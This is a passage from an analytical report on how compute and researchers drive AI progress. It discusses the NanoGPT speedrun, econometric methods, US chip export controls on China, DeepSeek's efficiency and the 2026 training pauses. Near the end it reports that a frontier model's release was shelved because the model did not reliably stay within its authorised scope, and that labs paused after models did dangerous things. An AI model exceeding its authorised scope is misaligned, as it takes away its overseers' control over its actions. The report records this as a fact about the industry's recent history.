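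The cost per 1 percent stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the idea equation, a β of one would have doubled the cost over that range, so METR's data imply a β close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimate may be this low only because two trends cancelled out, since the contributors said that good ideas were becoming scarcer while their own tools and intuition improved.

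The earlier part of the contest shows how borrowed ideas can distort an estimate. Until about the 19th record, a 1 percent improvement cost only around $200, because contestants were mostly copying or adapting techniques other people had developed. The cost then rose more than tenfold, and much of that rise occurred because contestants had run out of existing ideas to copy and had to come up with their own. Someone who fitted the idea equation to the whole contest would therefore overestimate how much harder ideas had become to find.

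Compute was a minor expense for the two contributors in METR's study. They each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Together they set 25 records. If each record took 24 hours, the average for the six sampled, their time was worth about $90,000 and compute was roughly 7 percent of the total cost. At OpenAI in 2024, compute was between 59 and 75 percent of the research budget.

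The difference is probably due largely to scale. A contestant can test an idea in a few minutes on a handful of chips, whereas a test near the frontier can cost millions of dollars. Using NanoGPT's 7 percent as the elasticity for a frontier company would therefore be a serious mistake. The speedrun is some evidence that small experiments can improve larger models, because contestants first developed the Muon optimiser for the speedrun and other developers have since widely adopted it. If that were typical, a company short of compute could keep making progress with smaller experiments. But some improvements work only at scale, as the comparisons of transformers with older designs suggest, and a contest like this would miss them.

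METR also gave AI agents the same task, with access to 32 chips. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of these runs. Human contestants and AI agents can evidently work with very different mixes of compute and labour. However, METR considered its agents' use of chips inefficient, so their spending is a poor basis for estimating σ.

### Experiments and surveys

The most direct solution is to change one input on purpose. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much their algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomise both the labour and the experimental compute available to their teams. Because the allocation is random, a difference in results can't be due to the best teams having attracted the most chips.

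Such an experiment would be expensive, and its results would need careful interpretation. Teams at the same company share code and discoveries, so a team with little compute could benefit from the work of a better-equipped one, which would make compute look less valuable than it is. A team whose compute suddenly doubles may have no experiments ready to run, though it might use the chips well six months later. If most progress comes from a few large advances, a company would need many teams or a long trial to distinguish the effect of compute from luck. Almost no one except the frontier companies could test ideas at full frontier scale. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, but this would help only if a shortage of compute affects both in the same way.

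A survey would be cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Suppose a manager answers 18 percent, 18 percent and 50 percent. The last answer implies that λ is about 0.58, since 2^0.58 is about 1.5. The first two answers are equal, so the inputs have equal weights. The formula for research effort then gives a σ of about one half. These three answers are enough to calculate all three unknowns, whereas decades of data might not be if researchers and compute grew in parallel. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed answers to these questions among the evidence they wanted companies to collect.

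The answers would be opinions, and people's accounts of their own work can be unreliable. A researcher who often waits for chips might overstate how much compute matters to the company, because extra compute for one person usually means less for a colleague. Managers would also need to know how long the change would last. With half the chips for a month, a team might postpone its experiments, but over two years it could learn to design smaller ones.

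Forecasters interested in shortages should ask about cuts as well as increases. If σ is 0.2 and the weights are equal, doubling one input raises research effort by only 17 percent, while halving it reduces effort by 41 percent. A manager could therefore be right that doubling compute would make little difference, even though losing half the company's chips would greatly reduce its research.

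## Using sudden changes to isolate the effect of one input

Investors tend to fund chips and researchers together, often because a company's research is already going well, and this makes the effect of each input hard to estimate. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024) traces the problem to work by Marschak and Andrews in 1944. Statisticians can't observe a company's productivity, but the company probably considers it when deciding how much of each input to buy. A plain regression of output on inputs then gives biased estimates of their effects, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias.

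Suppose a company's research output is proportional to the square root of its number of chips. A new idea doubles its output for any given number of chips, and impressed investors then quadruple its chips. Output rises fourfold, with half the increase (on a logarithmic scale) coming from the idea and half from the chips. An analyst who doesn't know about the idea sees chips and output both quadruple and concludes that the elasticity is one, twice its true value. Erdil and colleagues warn that the analyst can also underestimate the elasticity. If a failed project halves the company's output and the owners quadruple its chips to rescue it, output returns to its original level and the extra chips appear to have had no effect.

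Now suppose a fire destroys half the chips. Output falls by 29 percent, which gives the correct elasticity of one half, because the fire had nothing to do with how the research was going. Economists look for input shocks like this one, meaning sudden changes in the supply of a single input. The most useful kind is a natural experiment, an event that changes an input for some groups and not others for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

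### Four ways to make the comparison

An event study compares an outcome before and after an event, assuming that the outcome would otherwise have continued on its earlier path. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) used an event study to examine how often developers copied repositories of language-model code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around major US policy events such as chip export controls. For repositories associated with China, the average rose by 0.143 copies a week. But a popular new model released in the same weeks could also have caused the increase.

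Difference in differences subtracts the change in an unaffected group, which removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally. Copying of US-associated repositories rose by only 0.012 a week, so the difference is 0.131. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Analysts usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand, but even if they did, Chinese developers could have reacted more strongly to a new model that happened to suit them. Copying code is also a measure of interest, and is only weak evidence of how capable Chinese models became.

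The comparison group has to be unaffected by the change, and a rule can affect more people than its wording suggests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a US licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Comparing foreign users with Americans would have shown no effect on access, because both groups lost it.

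When a sudden change affects only one country or company, there may be no other similar enough to compare it with. Researchers can instead use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several unaffected countries or companies, with weights chosen to match the affected one before the change. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, gives the example of German reunification in 1990. The synthetic control for West Germany was 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands. The gap in income per person that opened up between West Germany and the synthetic control after 1990 is the estimated cost of reunification, assuming the two would otherwise have kept pace. Abadie advises against using the method if no weighted average matches the earlier record well.

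An instrumental variable, or instrument, is an outside factor that changes an input and affects the outcome only through that input. Suppose a storm delays some companies' data centres, leaving them with 20 percent fewer chips and 8 percent less research output than their rivals. Dividing 8 by 20 gives an elasticity of about 0.4. This estimate would be wrong if the storm also kept researchers at home, because the lost working time could have reduced output too.

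Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument when they estimated how easily AI companies replace researchers with compute. Local wages clearly affect what an AI company has to pay, and they argue that local wage trends are unlikely to change a global company's research methods in a short time, except through the cost of labour. That seems doubtful in San Francisco, where an AI boom could both raise local wages and improve research methods. The instrument was also much weaker in the frontier-experiments version of their estimate. Its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts the input, was 9.9 in that version, just below the usual minimum of 10, compared with 125 in the raw-compute version. Whitfill and Wu say they are still thinking about better instruments, and Erdil and colleagues found no satisfactory one for research inputs either.

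Some economists use a company's earlier inputs as instruments for its current ones, since a company that had many chips last year tends to have many this year. This is unpromising for AI because last year's chips also ran the experiments behind this year's algorithms, so they affect the outcome through those algorithms as well as through this year's chips.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed universities

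Very few studies have measured a loss of researchers and a loss of equipment in the same setting. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) does this for German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or politically unwelcome, and Allied bombing later destroyed university facilities. Some departments lost far more than others, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research, so Waldinger could compare how output changed in departments with large and small losses.

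In the short run, losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. If output follows a bell curve, a department at the 50th percentile would fall to the 42nd after losing the scientists and to the 48th after losing the capital. Departments eventually recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run. The effect of losing scientists also depended on who left, and losing stars was especially harmful.

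Taken at face value, the results imply an elasticity for scientists four times that for physical capital. Douglas and Verstyuk's exponents for AI research, 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing, have the same ratio, though they come from payroll data. But in Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI, compute counts for twice as much as staff. The fourfold ratio is a poor guide to what a frontier company would lose, because such a company can't test most of its ideas without a large cluster of chips, whereas a mid-century university department could do a lot of science with modest equipment.

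The quick recovery from bombing may not carry over either, because recovery depends on what the bombs destroyed. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched 244 heads of affected laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16 percent less on average, or 18 percent less when weighted by impact, and showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. Department colleagues whose own laboratories escaped damage were virtually unaffected, so wider trouble at the institution probably didn't cause the fall.

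The lasting harm came from losing specialised equipment and materials that scientists had developed themselves. In a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, one scientist lost genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only things they could buy again had at most a dip of about two years. Baruffaldi and Gaessler think this explains most of the apparent conflict with Waldinger. They add that a department can recover by renovating or hiring even when an individual scientist does not.

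A company that lost a data centre to a fire could buy new chips, so it might recover as quickly as the bombed departments Waldinger studied. But an export ban would prevent the company from buying replacements, so we can't use the bombing results to estimate how long the effects of a ban would last.

The dismissal results are harder to apply to AI because AI research findings spread much faster than scientific findings did in the 1930s. A company that loses a team can read its rivals' papers, build on their open models and hire people who know their methods. Losing a few researchers therefore probably does less lasting damage to an AI company than it did to a university department, unless the people who leave are the only ones who understand something important. A department's loss also overstates the loss to science as a whole, since many dismissed scientists kept working abroad.

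### Threats to the comparison at the AI frontier

There are so few frontier companies that it is hard to rule out chance as the cause of an effect. Analysts often test for chance by pretending that each unaffected company was the affected one and counting how many of these false effects are as large as the real one. With six companies, the affected one would show the largest effect by luck one time in six, so no result could reach the customary 5 percent threshold, which takes at least 20 companies. The scores are also noisy. At the current rate of 14 ECI points a year, a shock that slowed a company by a tenth would reduce its gain by 1.4 points a year, and the shortfall would take more than two years to exceed the margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score. Analysts have reason to doubt an estimate if unaffected companies show "effects" of similar size or if the estimate changes a lot when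 one company is left out.

Companies also act before a rule takes effect. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper sceptical of chip controls, Chinese companies responded to them by stockpiling chips and finding ways to use cloud computing. Stockpiling shows up as a jump in purchases shortly before the rule and a slump shortly after. If a company that normally buys 1,000 chips a quarter buys 2,000 in the quarter before a ban and none in the quarter after, sales appear to collapse even though the company has as many chips as it had planned. Abadie recommends moving the start of the event back to before anyone could have reacted. But companies can also prepare for a rule that never takes effect. The United States published a framework for controlling chip exports worldwide in January 2025 and rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

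Delays can instead make an input's effect look too small. A company keeps the chips it already has, and an algorithm that its researchers fail to discover this year might not have reached a released model until next year. The estimated effect therefore starts near zero and grows with each year after the event, so a study that ends early will show almost no effect. A longer study, however, also captures other changes that affect progress. For instance, any study that follows a 2022 or 2023 shock for two years includes the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, after which the frontier's pace of improvement on the ECI more than doubled.

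A long study period can also include the effects of other policies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists US chip controls that began in 2022, tighter versions in October 2023 and December 2024, and the worldwide framework of early 2025. The longest gap between these measures was about 14 months. If chips take two years to affect capability, an analyst can't attribute a change to any one measure. The first controls also came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off an investment boom. An analyst can recognize this problem when a slowdown or speed-up fits several dates equally well. The analyst can then estimate the combined effect of the policies, or look for companies that only one of them affected.

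A sudden cut in chip supply may also change what researchers work on. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, China's research shifted, relative to America's, towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. The measured effect of a ban on capability therefore combines the harm from fewer chips with any gain from these methods. This combined effect is the right measure for judging the ban, but it understates the elasticity of compute, which holds everything else fixed. A visible shift in research topics or hiring after the event suggests that an estimate has this bias.

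A sudden change can also affect the data used to measure it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that export controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their machines, especially any that contain smuggled chips. Reported compute would then fall by more than actual compute. The paper's dataset gained fewer Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022 but more again in 2024, so the paper concludes that the effect on its coverage is limited.

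Finally, the restricted group can copy the unrestricted one. Signs of this are that its scores rise soon after the others publish a method or release a model, and that the gap in capability stays narrow while the gap in chips widens. A difference-in-differences estimate then understates how much the lost chips would have mattered to a company working alone. The unrestricted group can also copy the restricted one. Jin and colleagues found that US developers widely adopted Chinese open models, some of which use methods that chip shortages may have encouraged. If those methods also improve American models, the comparison group does better because of the policy, and the estimate overstates how much the policy harmed China.

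### Why followers reveal little about the leader

Most shocks that governments impose on AI companies are aimed at followers, while most forecasts are about the leader. Evidence about one can be badly misleading about the other, as in this invented example. The leader gains 14 ECI points a year, all from its own research. A follower gains 4 points a year from its own research, plus as many points from copying the leader as the gap between them at the start of the year. The follower settles 10 points behind, where it also gains 14 points a year, 4 from research and 10 from copying.

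The table shows where the two companies settle after a shock halves what one of them gains from its own research.

| | Leader's yearly gain | Follower's yearly gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Shock to the follower | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Shock to the leader | 7 | 7 | 3 |

When the shock hits the follower, it drops back by 2 points, less than two months of progress, and then advances as fast as before. The same shock to the leader halves its pace, because the leader has nobody to copy. The follower's small loss therefore badly understates how much the input matters to the leader. Once the follower has caught up to within 3 points, it has less left to copy, so the shock halves the follower's pace too.

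In both cases the two companies end up growing at the same rate, so a difference-in-differences comparison of long-run growth would find no effect. The gap is also an unreliable measure, because it narrows by 7 points after the shock to the leader, while the frontier falls another 7 points behind its old path every year.

The result changes somewhat if copying requires the lost input. Suppose the follower's shock also halves the speed at which it can copy, because it has too few chips to train on what it learns. It then settles 24 points behind instead of 12, but still gains 14 points a year. Evidence from a follower can therefore help forecasters estimate how much compute it takes to keep up, which is useful for comparing countries. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the frontier would move with fewer chips.

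A synthetic control doesn't solve this problem, because no weighted average of weaker companies can equal the strongest one. Abadie suggests comparing growth rather than levels in such cases, but the followers' growth depends partly on what the leader has already done.

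## What chip restrictions show about the role of compute

Since October 2022, the United States has limited which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. This is probably the largest shock to a single input that any group of AI developers has faced. To learn about the role of compute from it, an analyst must first show that the rules reduced the computing power Chinese companies could use, and then that the reduction made their models worse. Many arguments about whether the controls worked skip the first step.

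### Four years of changing rules

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the history up to September 2025. The table adds the main decisions since then.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 |
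| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese companies find it harder to make their own AI chips |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia writes off billions of dollars of stock |
| August 2025 | Approves H20 sales for 15 percent of the proceeds | China discourages companies from buying |
| January 2026 | Considers licences for the more powerful H200 case by case | Almost no deliveries until August |
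| November 2026 | Requires licences for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one |

Chinese companies could still legally buy strong chips for a year after the first controls took effect in October 2022. Nvidia complied by cutting the speed at which its chips exchange data from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with these controls. The October 2023 rules also limited a chip's total processing performance. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H20 it then designed performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. An event study that starts in October 2022 therefore includes a year before the severe shock to legal purchases.

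The January 2026 rule loosened the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with individual review for chips up to the level of the H200, but capped shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to American customers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

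The rule on rented computing power took effect two days later. It also formally rescinded the worldwide chip framework of January 2025, which officials had said they would not enforce. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the 90-day grace period for existing providers runs from the effective date, so it ends in mid-February 2027. Any effect on models would come after that.

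### How much computing power the rules removed

Export licences are a poor measure of how many chips China receives. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved 879,000, according to congressional records described in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none of the H200s had arrived by May, and that an American official said in July that very few had shipped. Counting approvals as deliveries would therefore show a large increase in China's compute during a period when almost none of these chips arrived.

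American policy caused only part of this shortfall. China also restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that when Chinese regulators approved the first H200 deliveries in August, they required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. A study that attributed the whole shortfall to American policy would overstate what lifting the American controls could achieve. It could still use the shortfall to study the role of compute, but the Chinese restrictions may be related to how well the domestic industry was doing, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of compute.

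The number of chips near China's border is uncertain. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At a rough assumed price of $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, over six times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter, and deliveries before that quarter were negligible. Some chips may have changed hands without yet counting as revenue, but the 600,000 figure needs an explanation before anyone uses it to estimate Chinese compute.

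Companies also had four ways of getting computing power that sales under the current rules don't capture.

New chip restrictions take months to write, which gives buyers warning and time to stockpile. Chinese companies had an unusual advantage because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, China's competition regulator had required Nvidia in 2020 to let customers buy a year's supply of its chips. A year's supply can postpone a shortage by a year, though the stockpiled chips fall steadily further behind new ones.

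Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Company records contain only limited evidence. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found that Tencent had named restricted A100s in the documentation of an image model and that a related research team had used eight H100s. Those cases prove access to restricted chips, but eight chips are far too few to train a frontier language model.

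Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre without breaking the rules. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US government had advised that providing computing capacity was a service and fell outside the export regulations. Chip counts by country leave out this use. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States hosted about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China 15 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total and records where machines are, not who uses them. If Chinese companies had rented one fifteenth of the American capacity, they would have had a third more computing capacity than the Chinese total suggests.

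The new rule leaves some of this capacity available. A provider needs a licence once Chinese companies can use more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or a group of linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 (about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations) in a little over four months. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would take more than 50 years. The threshold therefore blocks frontier training runs but allows a good deal of experimentation.

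The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would reach half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Their share could rise even if China's total supply of computing power fell. If a country buys 30 units of computing power from domestic suppliers and 70 from abroad, and then 40 from each, the domestic share rises from 30 to 50 percent while the total falls by a fifth. Some "domestic" supply also relied on foreign factories, because Huawei used other design companies to have its Ascend chips made by TSMC in Taiwan.

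The evidence makes it very likely that Chinese companies had less compute than they would have bought without restrictions, particularly after 2023, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much less. An elasticity divides the percentage change in capability by the percentage change in compute, so analysts could not calculate one without that estimate, even if they measured the effect on capability perfectly.

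### What Chinese developers say about compute

Some of the most direct evidence that compute matters comes from developers with limited access to it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek published its V3.2 model in December 2025, its researchers wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because they had used less compute to train it, and that they planned to close the gap by using more.

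In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote vast amounts to next-generation research. If that is typical, the chip controls may hurt experiments more than final training runs, and data on training runs would miss much of the effect.

These people know their own bottlenecks better than outsiders do. They may also have reasons to emphasise chips, since a shortage is a more comfortable explanation for second place than weaker research, and complaining about it can help a company get government support. The V3.2 statement is the most useful of the three because it ties the shortage to a specific weakness that others can test.

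### Why a steady gap fits opposite stories

In early 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models on its capabilities index and found that the best Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Three years of restrictions left Chinese developers about as close as before, which could mean that the controls failed. It could also mean that the controls kept Chinese developers from catching up, since they had more researchers each year and could copy a growing stock of published methods. If the lag would have stayed at seven months without the controls, they had no effect, but if it would have shrunk to two months, they added five months to it. The observed record is the same in both cases, so a longer record of the same kind would not settle the question.

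Whether the gap is steady depends on whether it is measured in months or in ECI points. A seven-month lag was worth 3.5 points when the frontier was improving by 6 points a year, and it is worth about 8 at the current 14 points a year. A Chinese developer that stays exactly seven months behind is therefore falling further behind in capability. Newspaper reports usually give the gap in months, which favours the view that the controls did little.

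If compute alone explained the current 8-point ECI gap, American developers would be training with about 3.5 times as much compute as Chinese developers, assuming one log unit of effective compute is worth 6.5 points. If it is worth 3.7 points, they would be training with nine times as much. Both figures assume that the two countries' developers have equally good algorithms. If American developers in fact use 20 times as much compute, Chinese developers must be making up part of the difference through better methods, better data or copying. If American developers use only twice as much, compute explains a little over half of the gap at 6.5 points per log unit and about a third at 3.7.

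Comparing release dates introduces another error. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model four months after Anthropic released Mythos Preview. According to the blog Noahpinion, Anthropic had finished training Mythos in January and held it back over security concerns. Counting from the end of Mythos's training adds three months to the lag. A fair comparison would also subtract the time Z.ai waited before its own release, which was probably short.

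The gap also varies by task, even within a single field. By Z.ai's own account, which nobody had independently verified, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities (84.5 to 83.8 percent). On a test of turning those flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent to Mythos 5's 78 percent. In a timed version, it completed 58 percent as many tasks as Mythos 5 after two hours and 53 percent as many after six. Judged by the first test alone, the controls would seem to have achieved nothing. The other results suggest a large remaining gap, but they don't show whether chips caused it.

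A better comparison group would be companies behind the frontier that can buy any chip, such as the French company Mistral. If Chinese companies lost ground to them each time the rules tightened, that would be decent evidence that the restrictions had an effect. The comparison would still be rough, because the unrestricted companies also differ from DeepSeek or Alibaba in funding and staff.

### What GitHub copying can show

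In the event study described earlier, Jin and colleagues avoid the problem of an unobserved trend by looking at the weeks around four American policy events. The difference between the Chinese and American responses was largest around the events that directly restricted chips. They also compared language-model code with other code, which removes the effect of any general rise in activity on the site.

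The labels "China" and "United States" are very imprecise. Jin and colleagues didn't know where the developers were, so they assigned every copy made up to hour 17 of the day to China and every later one to the United States. The Chinese group therefore covers 18 of the 24 hours. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so those hours include the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. If developers copied code at an even rate, this group would contain three times as many copies, and the same percentage increase would look three times as large. That alone can't produce the reported difference of about twelvefold, but it makes the figure hard to interpret.

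The choice of events matters too. One of the four is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. Another is the December 2024 rule. DeepSeek released V3 within the five weeks the study examines after that rule, and the release could explain some of the copying.

The study's evidence that Chinese researchers turned to compute-saving methods after 2022 has a different weakness, because it compares the number of papers on these methods rather than their share of all AI papers. If the share were always a tenth in both countries, and China's total output grew from 1,000 papers to 2,000 while America's grew from 1,000 to 1,200, China's lead in papers on compute-saving methods would rise from zero to 80 without any change in emphasis. China's total output did grow quickly over this period.

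The copying of repositories measures interest in open models and responds fast enough to be useful in an event study. But developers can copy a repository without running it, so a change in copying isn't evidence that anyone had fewer chips. The study is therefore evidence of how a community reacted to American policy and has almost no bearing on the elasticity of capability with respect to compute.

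### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Gupta and colleagues argue that better software has made hardware limits futile. Their main case is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. The model matched or beat leading open models on several benchmarks. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, lower-precision arithmetic and software that spreads a model across many chips, all of which get more performance from weak hardware.

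The evidence that Tencent used H20s comes from Tencent itself, and a company with smuggled H100s would have strong reason to name a legal chip instead. Gupta and colleagues searched Tencent's published code and could rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and consumer graphics cards, but several restricted data-centre chips would have left the same signs as H20s.

Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, but Nvidia's specifications give it only about 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed. The H20 does much better on memory. By the six-operations rule, training Hunyuan-Large took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 5,000 H20s could do that in about 85 days, and 5,000 H100s in 13. If the claim is true, then, the restriction made the run take several times as much chip time but didn't prevent it. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations lasting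 100 days, a company would need nearly a million H20s, or about 150,000 H100s. Tencent's success with a medium-sized model is weak evidence that it could have managed a run that large.

The efficiency methods were also available to everyone. American companies use mixture-of-experts designs and low-precision arithmetic too, so these methods let companies in both countries get more capability from a given number of chips. They close a gap only if the restricted side adopts them earlier or gets more out of them.

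DeepSeek is a stronger example of scarcity causing innovation. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for managing communication, and wrote low-level code to hide the delays caused by the slow links between chips that the 2022 rules had imposed. But much of that work recovered performance that an unrestricted company would have had from the start, so it wouldn't have given an owner of H100s the same advantage.

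DeepSeek-V3's overall efficiency was impressive but in line with progress elsewhere. Its main training run used about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If efficiency triples every year, it rises about sevenfold in that time. V3 was the better model, so its real advantage was larger than sixfold, but higher estimates of efficiency growth would easily account for that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly on the existing trend. He supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on his interests.

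Copying could account for some of the rest. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use as training data. It attributed about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. They would contain very little text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens V3 was trained on, although a small number of good worked examples can matter a lot in the last stages of training. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training its R1 reasoning model on OpenAI's output, but acknowledged that text from the web may contain some.

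Distillation can teach a model to answer better, but it doesn't make a cluster of H800s run faster, so it doesn't explain DeepSeek's engineering. Fast training code, in turn, can't explain how a model acquires reasoning habits that resemble a competitor's. The cleanest test of distillation's contribution would be to train the same model twice with the same compute, once with the output of stronger models and once without it. A company could do this fairly cheaply at small scale, but as far as outsiders know, none has published the result for a leading Chinese model.

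Estimates of compute's role depend heavily on how Chinese labs have made progress with limited access to chips. If scarcity leads to better algorithms, those algorithms would partly make up for a chip shortage at the frontier. But if Chinese labs have relied mainly on copying, the leader couldn't expect to make up for a shortage the same way, because it has no one ahead of it to copy.

### How much compute past innovations needed

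A chip shortage could also slow research by limiting experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute that went into developing each one. He found that developers could have produced about half of them with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the amount needed had doubled every year.

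On this evidence, a company restricted to old or rented chips could keep discovering useful methods. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is almost 100 times Barnett's limit of eight H100s.

Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, however, because a catalogue would count each innovation as one entry regardless of how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to just two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which required very different amounts of compute. Google's researchers trained the larger of the original transformers in three and a half days on eight chips, while the team behind Chinchilla scaling trained more than 400 models to find its rule.

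A list of successes also leaves out the failures. If researchers try ten ideas for every one that works, the compute behind each success is a small part of what the whole search used. But Barnett measured the compute developers used, which may be more than they needed. A developer with unlimited chips has little reason to design small experiments, and a company under chip restrictions might have reached the same result with less compute.

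Finding an innovation also takes much less compute than benefiting from it. Foley and colleagues, in *LLM-e Guess* (2025), divided advances into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly with a lot of compute, then tested several on a scaled-down version of GPT-2. The first kind, which includes faster attention code and a better way of encoding word order, gave gains equivalent to using up to 3.5 times the compute. The second kind gave little benefit at that size and sometimes made the model worse. The transformer belongs to the second kind. A company could have invented it with eight chips but would have needed thousands to find out how much it helped.

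This suggests that chip restrictions hinder the discovery of ideas less than their use in large models. It would also explain how Chinese developers can publish excellent research and still trail the frontier, since the restrictions often keep out chips but not published ideas.

### The training pauses of 2026

The ideal experiment would take compute away from the leading developers, and the pauses of 2026 seem at first to come close to that. OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training intended for deployment for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a further pause covering training and other tool-using work with its most capable models.

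The companies kept their chips during the pause and could use them for other experiments, safety work or serving customers. The affected researchers could write code and plan the next run in the meantime. A pause changes how a company uses its compute without reducing the total, as a chip ban would. Progress after a pause could therefore look almost normal even if compute were essential.

The interruptions were also very short. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, while a single frontier model's score can be off by three points. Delayed training runs can catch up afterwards, and a model's release date depends on safety reviews as well as training. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Measuring progress by release dates would make that decision look like a slowdown in capability.

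OpenAI and Anthropic paused because their models had done dangerous things that weaker models could not have done, so the pauses came just when progress was unusually fast. A forecaster who compares the months before and after could easily mistake a return to the normal pace for an effect of the pause. The two companies also paused within weeks of each other, so there is no similar company to compare them with.

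## What limits on migration show about the role of researchers

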